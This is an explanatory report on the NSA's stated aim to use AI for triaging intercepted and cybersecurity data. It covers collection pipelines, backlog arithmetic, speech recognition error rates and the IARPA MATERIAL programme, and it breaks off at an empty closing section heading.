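# The NSA's plan to use AI to help analysts sift intercepted and cybersecurity data

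## What the NSA said it wants AI to do

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive computer networks. On 8 September 2026, David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency hopes artificial intelligence will let its analysts get through much more of the data it collects. He spoke on a panel at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington with officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

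Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* briefly quotes him as saying that the agency is looking "right now" at "how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". Triage here means deciding which items an analyst should look at first and which not at all. He also said "Volume has always been a problem" and spoke of getting "to the nuggets", which the story explains as getting there faster than before.

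The reporter paraphrases Imbordino as saying that AI tools will likely help analysts, in the near future, to weigh up disparate pieces of information "much more quickly" than they can with present methods, which may take days or weeks. Only "much more quickly" is a direct quotation. "Days or weeks" is the reporter's wording, and Imbordino may have meant a typical duration, a worst case or a loose illustration. The line under the headline makes a stronger claim, because it drops "likely" and describes tasks of that length being done "much faster".

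The remarks express two different hopes for AI. One is that better triage will bring analysts some items that nobody would otherwise have opened. The other is that AI will help analysts more quickly make sense of the scattered pieces of information they already have. A tool could help with one but not the other. Better triage could even lengthen an analyst's day if it turns up more messages that deserve a careful reading.

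In his reported remarks, Imbordino named no model or supplier. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, had said in late August only that the agency wants access to a wide range of them. Imbordino also gave no budget, accuracy target or measured result, and no date more exact than the near future. The phrase "looking at how to use" suggests that the agency is still exploring its options. This fits The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*, which had reported some months earlier that the agency was still grappling with how best to bring AI into its own operations. Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, had likewise said that the agency was trying to understand how the various models could be used.

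Officials have said for years that the NSA already uses AI on its data. The September remarks are best read as a senior official's on-the-record statement of the direction the agency wants to take.

*Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reported more sceptical views of AI from the same event, where government and industry leaders argued that simple attacks remain far more consequential than anything AI is doing. This bears on triage too. If most of the damage comes from stolen passwords and unpatched software, then much of what a cybersecurity analyst needs to find is ordinary, and the difficulty is that there is so much ordinary material to look through.

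### The agency and its two missions

Joshua Rudd, the Army general whom the Senate confirmed as NSA director in March 2026, identified signals intelligence and cybersecurity as the agency's two core missions in his written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*.

Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and from electronic signals such as radar. The official definition, which a senator quoted to Rudd in the same document, has three branches. Communications intelligence covers messages such as phone calls and emails. Electronic intelligence comes from emissions that carry no message, such as the pulses of an air-defence radar. Foreign instrumentation signals intelligence covers signals such as the measurements a missile transmits to its makers during a test flight. The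 volume of data that officials talk about therefore includes more than text and speech, and a tool that reads email well may be no use for analysing radar pulses.

The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* says that this mission covers only foreign powers, organisations and persons, and international terrorists. Americans' messages can still end up in the collection, but law and executive order restrict what the agency may do with them. The agency works from formal requirements that other parts of the government submit, so analysts do not choose their subjects freely. According to the overview, the work is hard because signals are growing in "volume, velocity and variety", and much of the material is in foreign languages and dialects and protected by codes and other security measures. An intercepted message may therefore need decrypting and translating before anyone can judge whether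 it matters.

Cybersecurity is the defensive half of the NSA's work. The NSA's director is also the National Manager for National Security Systems, the government networks that handle classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. The agency also gives some protection to the defence industrial base, the companies that build weapons and supply the armed forces. The NSA lists seven cybersecurity functions, including cryptography, products for the systems that control nuclear weapons, and intelligence to warn of malicious cyber threats.

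That last function involves both of the NSA's missions, which explains why the head of a cybersecurity office was talking about sifting intelligence. The NSA created the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. Its announcement, quoted in Seffers's *NSA Creates Cybersecurity Directorate*, called it an organisation that "unifies NSA's foreign intelligence and cyber defense missions". Defense One likewise describes the directorate as working on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence.

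This means handling two different kinds of material. Suppose intercepted messages, a form of signals intelligence, show a foreign hacking group renting a particular server. Understanding them means reading text that is probably in another language and full of slang. Defenders would then want to know whether any computer at an American shipyard has connected to that server. To find out, they would need to count and compare entries in network logs, which are machine-written records running to millions of near-identical lines. The reporter's phrase about disparate pieces of information would fit joining the two kinds of material, though the story gives no example from Imbordino.

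It is unclear how much of the agency he was speaking for. He runs the NSA's cybersecurity side, and by "we" on a conference panel he may have meant his directorate or the whole agency. Defense One presents his words as a plan for the mass of data that the NSA collects. That broader reading is reasonable, because other officials have said similar things about intelligence analysis in general, but his remarks alone do not establish it.

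Imbordino has worked in both intelligence gathering and cybersecurity. According to INSA's *David Imbordino*, a profile from a professional association for the intelligence world, he started at the NSA in 2001 in Tailored Access Operations, the unit that broke into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence. He holds two degrees in computer science, won awards for counterterrorism work in 2015 and later led the agency's election security effort. He was the directorate's acting head before becoming its first permanent head since his predecessor had retired about a year earlier. The Record learned of that appointment from people familiar with the matter, and the NSA declined to comment. The Five Eyes (2026) joint statement on AI and cyber risk, from June, indirectly confirmed it by listing him as the directorate's director, next to his counterparts from the other four countries.

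That statement is also typical of the alliance, which usually describes AI in public as a danger. In it, the alliance warned that the threat from advanced models was approaching a critical point, according to Gizmodo's *Top intel agencies say AI-driven cyber catastrophes are imminent*. At Billington, Imbordino was talking about the agencies' internal use of the same technology.

His directorate also houses a centre that protects AI systems from theft and attack. Rudd called it the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in his answers, but it is now the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order did not change the legal meaning of AI.

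### The vocabulary of sifting

An invented example can show how the terms officials regularly use to discuss this kind of work relate to each other. Suppose the NSA wants to know whether a foreign trading company is buying parts for another country's missile programme.

The company's sales manager emails a supplier to ask for forty guidance units by March. The request is the message's *content*. The *metadata* is the record of who contacted whom, when, where and how, such as one address writing to another at 9:14 on a Tuesday through a network in a certain city. Computers have long been good at sorting metadata because it needs no translating and fits into tables. Metadata can also remain readable when content does not, because encryption may hide a message's text but leave the addresses visible.

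The manager's email address can serve as a *selector*, an identifier the agency uses to pick a target's messages out of the traffic and leave the rest. A *query* is a search of data the agency has already collected, such as a search for every message from the past month that mentions a particular cargo ship. The distinction matters legally because separate rules govern whom the agency may target and what its analysts may search for afterwards.

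Suppose the query returns 3,000 messages and the analyst can read a hundred before going home. Triage means choosing which hundred to read. The crudest method is to sort by date. A better one might be to use a statistical program that scores each message by how closely it resembles others that proved useful. Neither method involves understanding the message in any strong sense, and both predate the current wave of AI by decades.

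A *language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can read, translate, summarise and answer questions. It could summarise one of the 3,000 Persian emails in English and note that the writer seems to be asking about a delivery date. It could do the same for all 3,000, which no analyst could, but some of the summaries would be wrong.

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search and databases. Asked which shipments might contain the guidance units, an agent could run the query itself, read the results, come across the name of a second company, look that up in a shipping register and draft a page of findings. (Intelligence officers also use "agent" for a human source. In writing about AI it always means software.)

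Imbordino said "an AI", which could mean anything in this range. The triage he described might be done by an older kind of scoring program or by a language model that reads every item. The work he hoped AI would do with scattered information sounds more like a job for an agent, but that is an inference from what commercial products now do, and nothing he is reported to have said confirms it.

The same caution applies to most of what outsiders say about the NSA's tools. On-record statements by officials are few and general, and reporters add details from unnamed sources. The documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe some systems in detail, but as they were more than a decade ago. Outsiders can also look to civilian systems that do similar jobs in hospitals, law firms or corporate security teams, but those results may not carry over to the NSA, whose material is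 harder to read and whose targets are often trying to hide.

### An old aim

Rudd gave the committee a fuller statement of this ambition in January 2026, eight months before the Billington panel. Asked about the role of AI in cybersecurity and intelligence, he wrote that as the volume, velocity and complexity of data keep growing, AI lets the NSA "process and analyze information at unprecedented speed and scale". He also wrote that it could uncover threats that human analysis alone would never detect, which goes further than Imbordino, who spoke of reaching the same nuggets sooner.

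Rudd was still a nominee when he wrote this. As deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, he read NSA reports but was not responsible for producing them, and he introduced his account of the agency's record with "my understanding is". He wrote that the NSA had been at the forefront of AI for "over six decades", beginning with pattern recognition on encrypted data. The claim is plausible if AI includes the statistical methods that codebreakers ran on early computers. But the agency's long experience is mostly with programs that count, match and score, rather than with language models, which became useful for this sort of work only in the last few years.

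In a March 2024 records request, the civil liberties group ACLU (2024) quoted officials as saying that the NSA had used AI "for a very long time" in gathering intelligence. It also quoted the NSA's aim, shared with other agencies, of "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle". The ACLU argued that the public knew little about how these tools affect Americans. It said the agencies may use AI to pick new surveillance targets and process intercepted calls, and it requested the documents to find out whether they do.

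An older article, GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, comes closest to what Imbordino said. It reported that NSA researchers had begun exploring automated sorting, which amounts to triage. In its example, software would go through a very large pile of documents and separate those analysts ought to see from the irrelevant ones faster than a person could. The article also warns, as Imbordino's reported remarks do not, that a system trained on too narrow a range of examples behaves unpredictably when given something unlike them. The article used facial recognition to illustrate this, but an intelligence agency has particular reason to worry, because the message it most wants to find may not resemble anything it has found before.

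The NSA presumably has some evidence on whether any of this has worked. When the committee asked Rudd what benchmarks he would use to judge the agency's analysis, he replied that it already has several qualitative and quantitative tools for assessing the value of its intelligence, and that he would also seek feedback from the officials and commanders who read it. He gave no figures, and the question was not specifically about AI.

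Since September the plans appear to have grown. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) describes a reported reorganisation of the agency around AI. Paul Nakasone, a former director, thought it was probably necessary, but said its success would depend on how well the agency carries it out and on a workforce under growing pressure from retirements. The Record reported that thousands of career staff had already left during the previous year, after the Trump administration pressed the agency to shrink. A smaller staff makes automated triage more attractive, but it also leaves fewer experienced people to notice when the software ranks the wrong messages highest.

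## How data travels from interception to an analyst, and where the backlog forms

An intercepted message goes through several stages before it can appear in a report. Where AI could save time depends on which stage causes the backlog.

The fullest unclassified account of the stages is the National Academy of Sciences' *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015). After the Snowden leaks, the government asked an expert committee whether better software could replace bulk collection. The committee took briefings from the NSA and produced a simple model in which the agency extracts data from a signal, filters it, stores what is left, analyses it and disseminates the results. *NSA's Civil Liberties and Privacy Protections for Targeted SIGINT Activities* (Richards, 2014), a report from the agency's privacy office, uses slightly different terms for its four steps, which are acquire, analyse,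 retain and disseminate. Both accounts are more than a decade old, as are the leaked documents that describe the actual systems.

### From a signal to a stored record

The NSA listed the steps of collection in a public statement of August 2013, *The National Security Agency* (2013). Staff first identify a foreign person or organisation likely to have information the government has asked for. They then work out whom the target talks to and how, find the infrastructure that carries the messages, and look for a weakness that lets the agency in. For the invented trading company that is buying missile parts, they would need to know that the sales manager uses email and which cables carry his provider's traffic.

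Far more than the manager's email comes in at that point. Modern networks mix many people's traffic on one channel, and the National Academy of Sciences committee noted that a listener can almost never find a place to pick up only one person's messages, as a tap on an old landline could. A machine has to examine every piece of data that passes, even if it then discards it. Collection worked differently under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed the NSA to target foreigners abroad through US companies without individual warrants. The NSA supplied selectors such as email addresses, and the companies had to help it obtain the matching communications.

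Software has to do some decoding before any filter can look for the manager's address. It turns the signal into a digital stream, strips off the layers of internet protocol and reassembles the pieces into an email or the audio of a call.

Agency staff write a rule, which the committee called a discriminant, and the filter automatically keeps whatever fits it. A narrow rule might keep only email to or from one address. One of the committee's broader examples was all telephone calls from France to Yemen. Without a rule, the filter keeps everything. The rule must be simple enough to run in real time, because unfiltered data remains in the machine for only minutes or hours. That makes the filter an unlikely place for a language model, which needs far more computing per item than comparing addresses does. No later tool can recover what the filter drops, so if the manager opens a second account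 that the agency does not know about, those messages are lost.

The leaked documents describe a system that postponed much of this choice. XKEYSCORE, which the NSA shared with several allied agencies, kept all the traffic that reached its collection sites for a few days so that analysts could search it. Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee (2015), in *XKEYSCORE*, reported that in 2008 it had about 150 sites around the world and more than 700 servers. A companion article from The Intercept (2015) added that by 2009 some sites were each receiving over 20 terabytes a day. (A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes.)

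XKEYSCORE made this mass searchable by labelling it. Analysts and engineers wrote rules that each matched one kind of traffic, and by 2010 there were almost 10,000 of them. The software tested each incoming stream against the rules, gave it at most one category and attached any number of tags. When an Arabic speaker logged in to Yahoo's email service, for example, the category recorded a Yahoo login and one of the tags recorded the language setting. Where simple patterns were not enough, programmers wrote longer code that could reach sites worldwide within hours. These rules identified types of traffic well, but they could not be used to determine whether a message about "parts" meant missile parts or tractor parts.

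Analysts also could not read some of the labelled material. One tag marked messages encrypted with PGP, a widely used encryption program, so analysts knew that a message existed but not what it said. Nor could a keyword search find a word in recorded speech until a person or machine had transcribed it. The NSA kept voice intercepts in a separate store called NUCLEON. According to Marquis-Boire and colleagues, in 2013 it took in 700,000 voice, fax, video and tag files a day and had more than 8,000 users. That is about 88 files per user per day. If each were a three-minute call, every user would have to listen for more than four hours a day to keep up, and many presumably had other work.

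How long the agency stores an item determines how long an analyst has to find it. In 2009, XKEYSCORE's sites held content for three to five days and metadata for 30 to 45 days. An analyst who learned of the sales manager two weeks late could still have seen from the metadata that he had emailed a supplier, but his request for forty guidance units would have been lost unless someone had already moved the email to a longer-term database. The sites could therefore delete an item that no person or rule had judged unimportant.

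### From a stored record to a report

Analysts search the stored data rather than reading all of it. An analyst usually starts from a known identifier, which the National Academy of Sciences committee called a seed, and queries the databases for everyone who has been in contact with it. The results can lead to further queries. With special approval, an analyst can also set up a standing query that runs every day and returns anything new about an active target. Data that no query returns stays unread, and this probably includes most of what is stored. The committee reported its understanding that analysts never examine most of the data incidentally collected about Americans.

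XKEYSCORE sent a single query to all its sites at once. A query could also describe behaviour instead of naming a person. Marquis-Boire and colleagues described a slide showing a search for everybody in Pakistan who visited particular German-language message boards. Such searches can turn up people the agency has never heard of, but most of the results may be people of no intelligence interest, such as students and engineers, and someone has to go through them all.

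The committee's study illustrates the analyst's work with six invented phone records. In the first, one number calls a second for just under four minutes. Nineteen seconds after that call ends, the second number calls a third. The committee suggested that the person using the second number might be relaying a message. Another record shows a 73-minute call to a foreign number. For another, the analyst looks up the number in a directory and learns that the call was probably a pizza order. Sorting out six records like these takes a minute or two, but a query that returns 3,000 takes much longer, and every directory lookup adds to the time.

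The analyst reads what looks promising, leaves the rest and saves the useful items in a working file. Until software starts ranking results, the reading order depends on the analyst's judgment and on how the search tool happens to sort the list.

What the analyst finds may then go into a report for other analysts, military commanders or policymakers. In this last stage the agency removes much of the detail it has gathered. *U.S. Person Privacy Protections in the Production and Dissemination of Serialized Intelligence* (Richards, 2017) examines how the agency protects information about Americans in these reports. According to the committee, the agency usually hides an American's identity until a reader asks for it and gives a valid reason. A report on the trading company might therefore identify the maker of the guidance units only as "a US company", and a customs investigator who needed the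 name would have to request it. Each request takes more staff time after the analyst has finished reading.

Much less is public about how the system works now. The NSA has not recently confirmed whether XKEYSCORE still runs, how long its successors keep data or how many items reach analysts. Encryption was already more common in 2015 than in 2009, so a similar system would probably now yield less readable content from the same cables. One current NSA policy, dated 29 June 2023, is partly public. It implements a presidential order on surveillance safeguards by setting binding guidance for everyone in the US signals intelligence system (NSA, 2023).

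Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA is replacing its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, and a former official expected all five centres to be fully working by January 2027. It is unclear from the reports whether the AI centre will run the tools that sort incoming data or only supply them to the other four.

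### What the agency's 2013 volume figures imply

In its August 2013 statement, the NSA also gave rare public figures on how much data it selects for review. It put the internet's traffic at 1,826 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), a number it took from an unnamed technology company. The agency said it "touches" about 1.6% of this traffic and selects 0.025% of that 1.6% for review.

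The first percentage gives about 29.2 petabytes a day. The agency selects 0.025% of that, about 7.3 terabytes a day, for review. Dark Reading's *NSA* gives 7,250 gigabytes, a difference due to rounding. This total for the whole agency is little more than a third of what a single busy XKEYSCORE site had been receiving four years earlier.

The NSA then added that its analysts look at 0.00004% of the world's traffic, "less than one part in a million". But multiplying the agency's own figures, 0.016 and 0.00025, gives 0.000004, which is 0.0004%, or four parts in a million. The agency had understated the share by a factor of ten, perhaps by misplacing a zero. Techdirt's *Did The NSA Think The Public Can't Do Math?* (2013) mocked the statement four days after it came out, and the wrong figure is still on the agency's website.

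The agency also compared its "total collection" to an area smaller than a dime on a basketball court. A dime covers a little over half a millionth of a full-size court, so the comparison matches the mistaken figure. The correct figure would take about seven dimes. More importantly, the dime represents only the data selected for review. The 1.6% that the agency touches would cover about 75 square feet.

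Which of these areas count as collection depends on how the term is defined. The statement does not define "touches", which might include data that a filter briefly examined and dropped. The National Academy of Sciences committee counted data as collected only once the government had stored it, but acknowledged the view that the intrusion on privacy begins when a machine first captures the signal.

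The figures are even less useful for judging how much people read. If just a thousandth of those 7.3 terabytes were plain text, it would come to about 1.2 billion words, and some 10,000 people would each have to read for eight hours to get through one day's text. So "look at" must mostly mean that software processes the data or that analysts could open it if they chose. Bytes are also a poor measure of a message's value. The email ordering guidance units takes up less space than a second of video, and because video makes up much of internet traffic, a tiny share of the bytes could still contain a great many private messages.

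### Network logs, malware and intelligence about hackers

Imbordino's cybersecurity staff get some of their material from owners who share it. A company that suspects a break-in may give the agency its network logs or a malware sample, which is a copy of a malicious program recovered from an infected machine. The agency can compare these with what it has learned about foreign hackers from intercepts. XKEYSCORE also served this purpose. The Intercept found that some XKEYSCORE rules recognised the traffic of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Other leaked documents described how analysts could watch another country's hackers at work, identify their victims and collect what the hackers had stolen.

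AFCEA's *Stealth in the Face of Adversaries* reports on a conference talk in which Daniel McCormack, the cybersecurity directorate's chief information officer, explained why joining these sources is useful. He described a company that reports one finding about one victim. He said the NSA can add three more from its own intelligence, then look for the same signs across everyone it works with and go from three to 300 "very, very quickly". He gave no specific case or timing.

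Much of the delay probably comes before and after that search. In the example of the American shipyard, suppose the hackers rented their server in March. The shipyard's logs may record times in another time zone, and the server's address may have belonged to a harmless business in February. If the logs are on the shipyard's own computers, the agency has to ask for them, and may be unable to explain why because the intercepted message that prompted the request is secret. Such problems are ordinary in these investigations, though the NSA has not described them in public. Software can convert the times and check who held the address, but it cannot authorize the shipyard's lawyers to share the logs.

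The evidence has become harder to recognise. Software can search other machines for exact copies of a malware sample, but McCormack said that intruders now use malware only where they must and otherwise move around with administrators' own passwords and tools. Their activity in the logs therefore looks like an administrator's normal work. The best of them wait and study the network's documentation before doing anything else.

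Other intruders move very fast. At the October conference where he discussed the reorganisation, Nakasone cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike, Otto reported. According to those figures, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others, down from hours in 2018. Defenders need an alert within minutes to stop them. Patient intruders may show up only when someone compares months of records, so catching them depends more on how long the agency or the victim keeps its logs.

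When the joining works, it also makes more work. If one company's report turns into 300 leads, somebody has to check 300 leads.

### How a backlog grows, and what AI would change

The NSA has never published the length of its queues, so the figures here are hypothetical. If 10,000 items arrive each day and analysts can read 8,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 a day and reaches 60,000 after 30 days. The whole staff would need 7.5 days to read that many, so an item that joins the back of the queue on day 30 waits 7.5 days to be read. After another 30 days, the wait for a new item is 15 days.

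A real queue would not grow forever, because items are stored for a limited time. If they expire after five days, the longest that XKEYSCORE's sites kept content, the wait reaches five days on day 20, with 40,000 items in the queue. From then on, about 2,000 items expire unopened every day and the backlog stays the same length. A manager who watches only that length might conclude that the problem had stabilized.

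AI could help with this queue in at least three ways, with different results. One is to filter out worthless items. If software discarded 3,000 of each day's arrivals, analysts would have only 7,000 new items to read. They would then have time for 1,000 old items a day and, if nothing expired, would clear the backlog of 60,000 in 60 days. But if one in a hundred of the discarded items mattered, the agency would lose 30 important items a day, and nobody would notice because nobody reads the discards. A careful agency would have people check a random sample of them, which would use up some of the time saved.

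Reordering the queue lets analysts read the most important items first, but it doesn't shorten the queue, because they still read 8,000 items a day. Suppose 100 of each day's arrivals matter. By day 30, analysts who read items in order of arrival are reading messages that are six days old, while a good ranking would let them read all 100 on the day they arrive. But if the queue never empties, the lowest-ranked items are never read, so they are effectively discarded unless a later query finds them in the database. Ranking seems the closest fit to the triage that Imbordino described.

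Software could also do some of the reading, for example by summarising each item. In the example, the analysts would keep up with arrivals if each item took 20% less time. If each took a third less, they could read 12,000 a day and clear the backlog in a month. Whether they save that much depends on how often they have to check the summary against the original.

Faster reading may only move the queue to another stage. If one item in a hundred leads to a draft report, reading 8,000 items a day produces 80 drafts and reading 12,000 produces 120. If editors and reviewers can handle only 90 a day, 30 drafts pile up each day, and the officials waiting for reports see much less improvement than the analysts do. Better tools at earlier stages lengthen the reading queue, because each recording a machine transcribes is another item somebody could read. An official who says "faster" could therefore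 be referring to one stage, while the whole process takes almost as long as before.

Meanwhile, the NSA has had fewer people to read what it collects. Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* reported, citing three unnamed people, that the agency shed around 2,000 people in 2025. Some were dismissed, while others left voluntarily or agreed to resign early in exchange for continued pay for a set period. The NSA declined to comment. Its staff numbers are classified, but a 2024 document on a State of Maryland website put them at about 39,000 civilian and military employees, which would make the loss around 5%.

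Nobody outside the agency knows how many of the 2,000 were analysts. If the loss fell evenly and reading capacity dropped by 5%, the analysts in the example would read 7,600 items a day instead of 8,000. The daily shortfall would rise from 2,000 to 2,400, so the backlog would grow 20% faster. After 30 days, 72,000 items would be waiting, or about nine and a half days of work. The backlog's growth changes by a larger percentage than reading capacity does because the analysts were already falling behind. Likewise, a modest gain in capacity from AI would slow that growth by a larger percentage.

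Hiring cannot quickly make up for the loss. Richards explained in 2014 that new employees got access to signals intelligence data only after the agency had checked their clearances, training and need for it. The training included at least three courses on privacy and compliance. Former employees could return to useful work sooner, and the agency seems to want them. *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) reports that a former official told the Washington Post the NSA was "begging people to come back, especially leaders". Leaders may help the reorganisation succeed, but the agency also needs people to read the data in the queue.

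## Turning speech and foreign languages into searchable text

Many of the items in that queue are phone calls, which a text search can't find by their content. A search for "missile" looks for that sequence of letters, but a recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave, typically 8,000 a second on a phone line, and two people who say "missile" produce different lists. An email in Persian is text, but its letters don't match those in an English query. Analysts could still find the sales manager's calls through the metadata if they knew his number, but they could not find them by searching for what he said.

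Listening is also slow. People can skim a list of written results but have to listen to audio more or less in order, according to *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field.

### From a recording to a list of names

*Human Language Technology in Your Future* (Kulman, 2006), a leaked article from an NSA staff newsletter, listed nine kinds of language software that the agency was developing. Five of them would turn one of the sales manager's calls into text that an English-speaking analyst could search.

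Language identification usually comes first, because a speech recogniser set to Arabic will produce nonsense from Persian speech. This step remains a source of error. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. The system sometimes confused closely related languages, and some versions wrote the words in the wrong alphabet. Specifying the language in advance largely solved the alphabet problem, but an agency that has just intercepted an unknown caller may not know which language the caller is speaking.

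Speech recognition then produces a transcript in the original language. In one common modern design, one part of the program condenses the sound into numbers, and another writes the text piece by piece, choosing what is likely given the sound and the words so far. When the sound is unclear, such a program tends to write something plausible rather than leave a gap. It learns mainly from recordings that people have transcribed, and works best on similar speech.

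Speaker recognition compares a voice with stored ones, regardless of the words spoken. Software builds a mathematical model of a person's voice, known as a voiceprint, from features such as pitch. This lets analysts find a target who has switched phones. The Intercept (2018) reported from leaked documents that the NSA was doing this by 2003. Accuracy depends heavily on how closely the conditions of the new recording match those of the stored one. Some targets disguised their voices, and by 2010 the agency had software to look for that. The software found at least 80 altered voices in Yemen among more than a million pieces of audio.

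Machine translation turns the transcript into English and carries over any mistakes in it. Finally, information extraction picks out people, places, companies and dates, so a database can list every call that mentions a certain port. Names are hard to process at every step. Zavorin, Bills and colleagues (2020) explained in *Corpora for Cross-Language Information Retrieval in Six Less-Resourced Languages* that a particular name may not appear in the software's training data and that the software may mistake it for an ordinary word.

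### Counting the errors

Engineers usually grade a machine transcript by its word error rate. They compare it with a careful human transcript and count the words that the machine replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions). They divide the total by the number of words spoken.

Suppose the sales manager says, "Please tell Karimi that the forty guidance units must reach the port at Bandar Abbas before the end of March." In transcribing these 20 words, the machine writes "cream" for "Karimi", drops the "the" before "forty" and adds "very" before "end". Those three errors give a word error rate of 15%.

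Two of those errors are harmless, but the third removes the only person's name, so a search for Karimi will miss the call. Another program might write "should" for "must", drop "that" and add "very". It would also score 15%, but any search an analyst is likely to run would still find the call.

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognition systems on 300 English workplace recordings that contained 1,482 exact values, such as identifiers and file paths. Word error rate was a poor guide to which systems got these values right, because those with lower rates did only slightly better overall. The best system got 91.8% of the values right, but no system got every value right in more than 68.7% of the recordings.

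Transcription errors affect phrases more than single words. If each word has an independent 85% chance of being right, a three-word phrase will be entirely correct about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If the manager uses the phrase three times, the chance that at least one copy is correct rises to about 94%. But errors are not really independent, and a system that has never encountered the name Karimi may get it wrong every time. A rough transcript can therefore be good enough to find some calls about a subject, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that the subject never came up.

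### What the NSA had by 2013

The NSA was using speech recognition long before the technology could produce a readable transcript of an ordinary phone call. According to The Intercept's *The Computers Are Listening*, the agency introduced RHINEHART in 2004, a tool that let analysts search large volumes of speech for keywords. Counterterrorism analysts searched for terms such as "detonator" and "hydrogen peroxide". Persian speakers searched for "negotiations" or "America" and found an important call about the formation of a new Iraqi government. In 2006 the NSA deployed a successor, VoiceRT, in Baghdad to index a million recordings a day, and by 2010 it could handle more than 25 foreign languages. The agency then replaced VoiceRT with a faster system, apparently called SPIRITFIRE.

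NSA staff newsletters reported successes with these tools. *SIGINTers Use Human Language Technology to Great Advantage, Isolate Conversation* describes a site that isolated a call about a bomb threat in under four minutes, a job that might previously have taken all of its linguists most of a day. But the newsletters promoted the tools to staff, and one successful search does not show how often others failed.

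A leaked British document, the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group's *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), gives word error rates for three commercial products tested on intercepted calls, mostly in Northern Irish accents. The best was Byblos, from the American company BBN, which the NSA had been running for at least ten years. Its error rate was 63%, and the other two scored 82% and 101%. A rate can exceed 100% because the software can add any number of words that nobody said.

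In a sample from the document, a speaker said "great", "OK" and "that's perfect", which Byblos as delivered transcribed as "critical credit book books post post purple". After training on similar calls, it transcribed "that's perfect" correctly but still missed "Derry" and "Thursday", the words an investigator would probably have wanted most.

GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, found unaided transcripts of this quality worthless but could still use the software for narrower tasks. It adjusted a recogniser with an error rate above 100% to pick out strings of digits, since recognising ten digits is much easier than choosing among tens of thousands of words. The program reliably detected when Caribbean drug runners were reading out phone numbers.

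Better general transcripts required training on real intercepts, and the working group put the cost of transcribing speech for this at about £1,500 an hour. Systems had less material to learn from in rarer languages. The NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011) described Spanish as the most mature language and Pashto and Farsi as held back by a shortage of training data. Noisy radio also seriously degraded the results, though analysts could still find target speakers on unknown frequencies. The agency did not expect industry to meet this need because most of the languages it required were unlikely to be profitable for commercial companies, according to a 2006 NSA newsletter.

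### MATERIAL and the rarer languages

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence, began a 47-month programme called MATERIAL in October 2017 to address this problem. An analyst would type a query in English, and the system would search text and recordings in a language such as Somali and return short English summaries. NIST, the standards institute that ran the evaluations, gives "effective triage" as one purpose in *IARPA Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)*.

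The programme deliberately kept training material scarce. For each of the first six languages, Zavorin and colleagues reported, teams received 800,000 words of text with English translations and between 77 and 180 hours of transcribed phone conversations. They learned which language they would be working on only when IARPA released the data. The test collection for each language held about 15,000 documents, with roughly three texts for every recording. Some queries were for a particular word or phrase, and others were for anything about a concept. To make the task harder, the organisers included names, words with several meanings and words that sound alike.

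The scoring formula started at a perfect 1 and subtracted the share of relevant documents that the system missed. It also subtracted the share of irrelevant documents that the system returned, multiplied by 40 in the final phase. Suppose 20 of 10,020 documents are relevant, and a system finds 17 of them but also returns 10 irrelevant ones. It has missed 15% of the relevant documents and returned 0.1% of the irrelevant ones, so it scores 1 − (0.15 + 40 × 0.001), or 0.81. In this example, missing one relevant document lowers the score as much as returning 12.5 irrelevant ones, which suits an agency that would rather check a few useless messages than miss an important one.

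*Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports the final-phase scores of three teams for Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. The scores ranged from about 0.79 to 0.85 for text and from 0.65 to 0.80 for speech. Every team did worse on speech than on text in every language.

Those speech scores are high considering how inaccurate the transcripts could be. In *Improving low-resource ASR performance with untranscribed out-of-domain data*, Billa (2021), who worked on the programme, reduced the word error rate on phone conversations only to about 44% in Farsi and 46% in Kazakh. But most of the programme's test recordings came from broadcasts or similar sources, which are easier to transcribe. A search limited to phone calls would presumably have scored lower.

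Agarwal and colleagues also reduced the effect of recognition errors by keeping the recogniser's alternative words and their probabilities. If the recogniser gave "cream" a 60% chance and "Karimi" 30%, an ordinary transcript would contain only "cream", but their system could still use the 30% for "Karimi" when estimating whether the call was relevant.

IARPA (2021) announced that the teams had exceeded expectations. C4ISRNET's *Here's how intelligence agencies can search foreign documents without learning the language* (2022) quoted a manager at BBN, by then part of Raytheon, making a similar claim about its own system. Both had an interest in the programme's success, but the published scores show that the method worked. IARPA's manager hoped it would "soon" be a standard tool for analysts, so it probably was not one yet.

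### How well machines transcribe now

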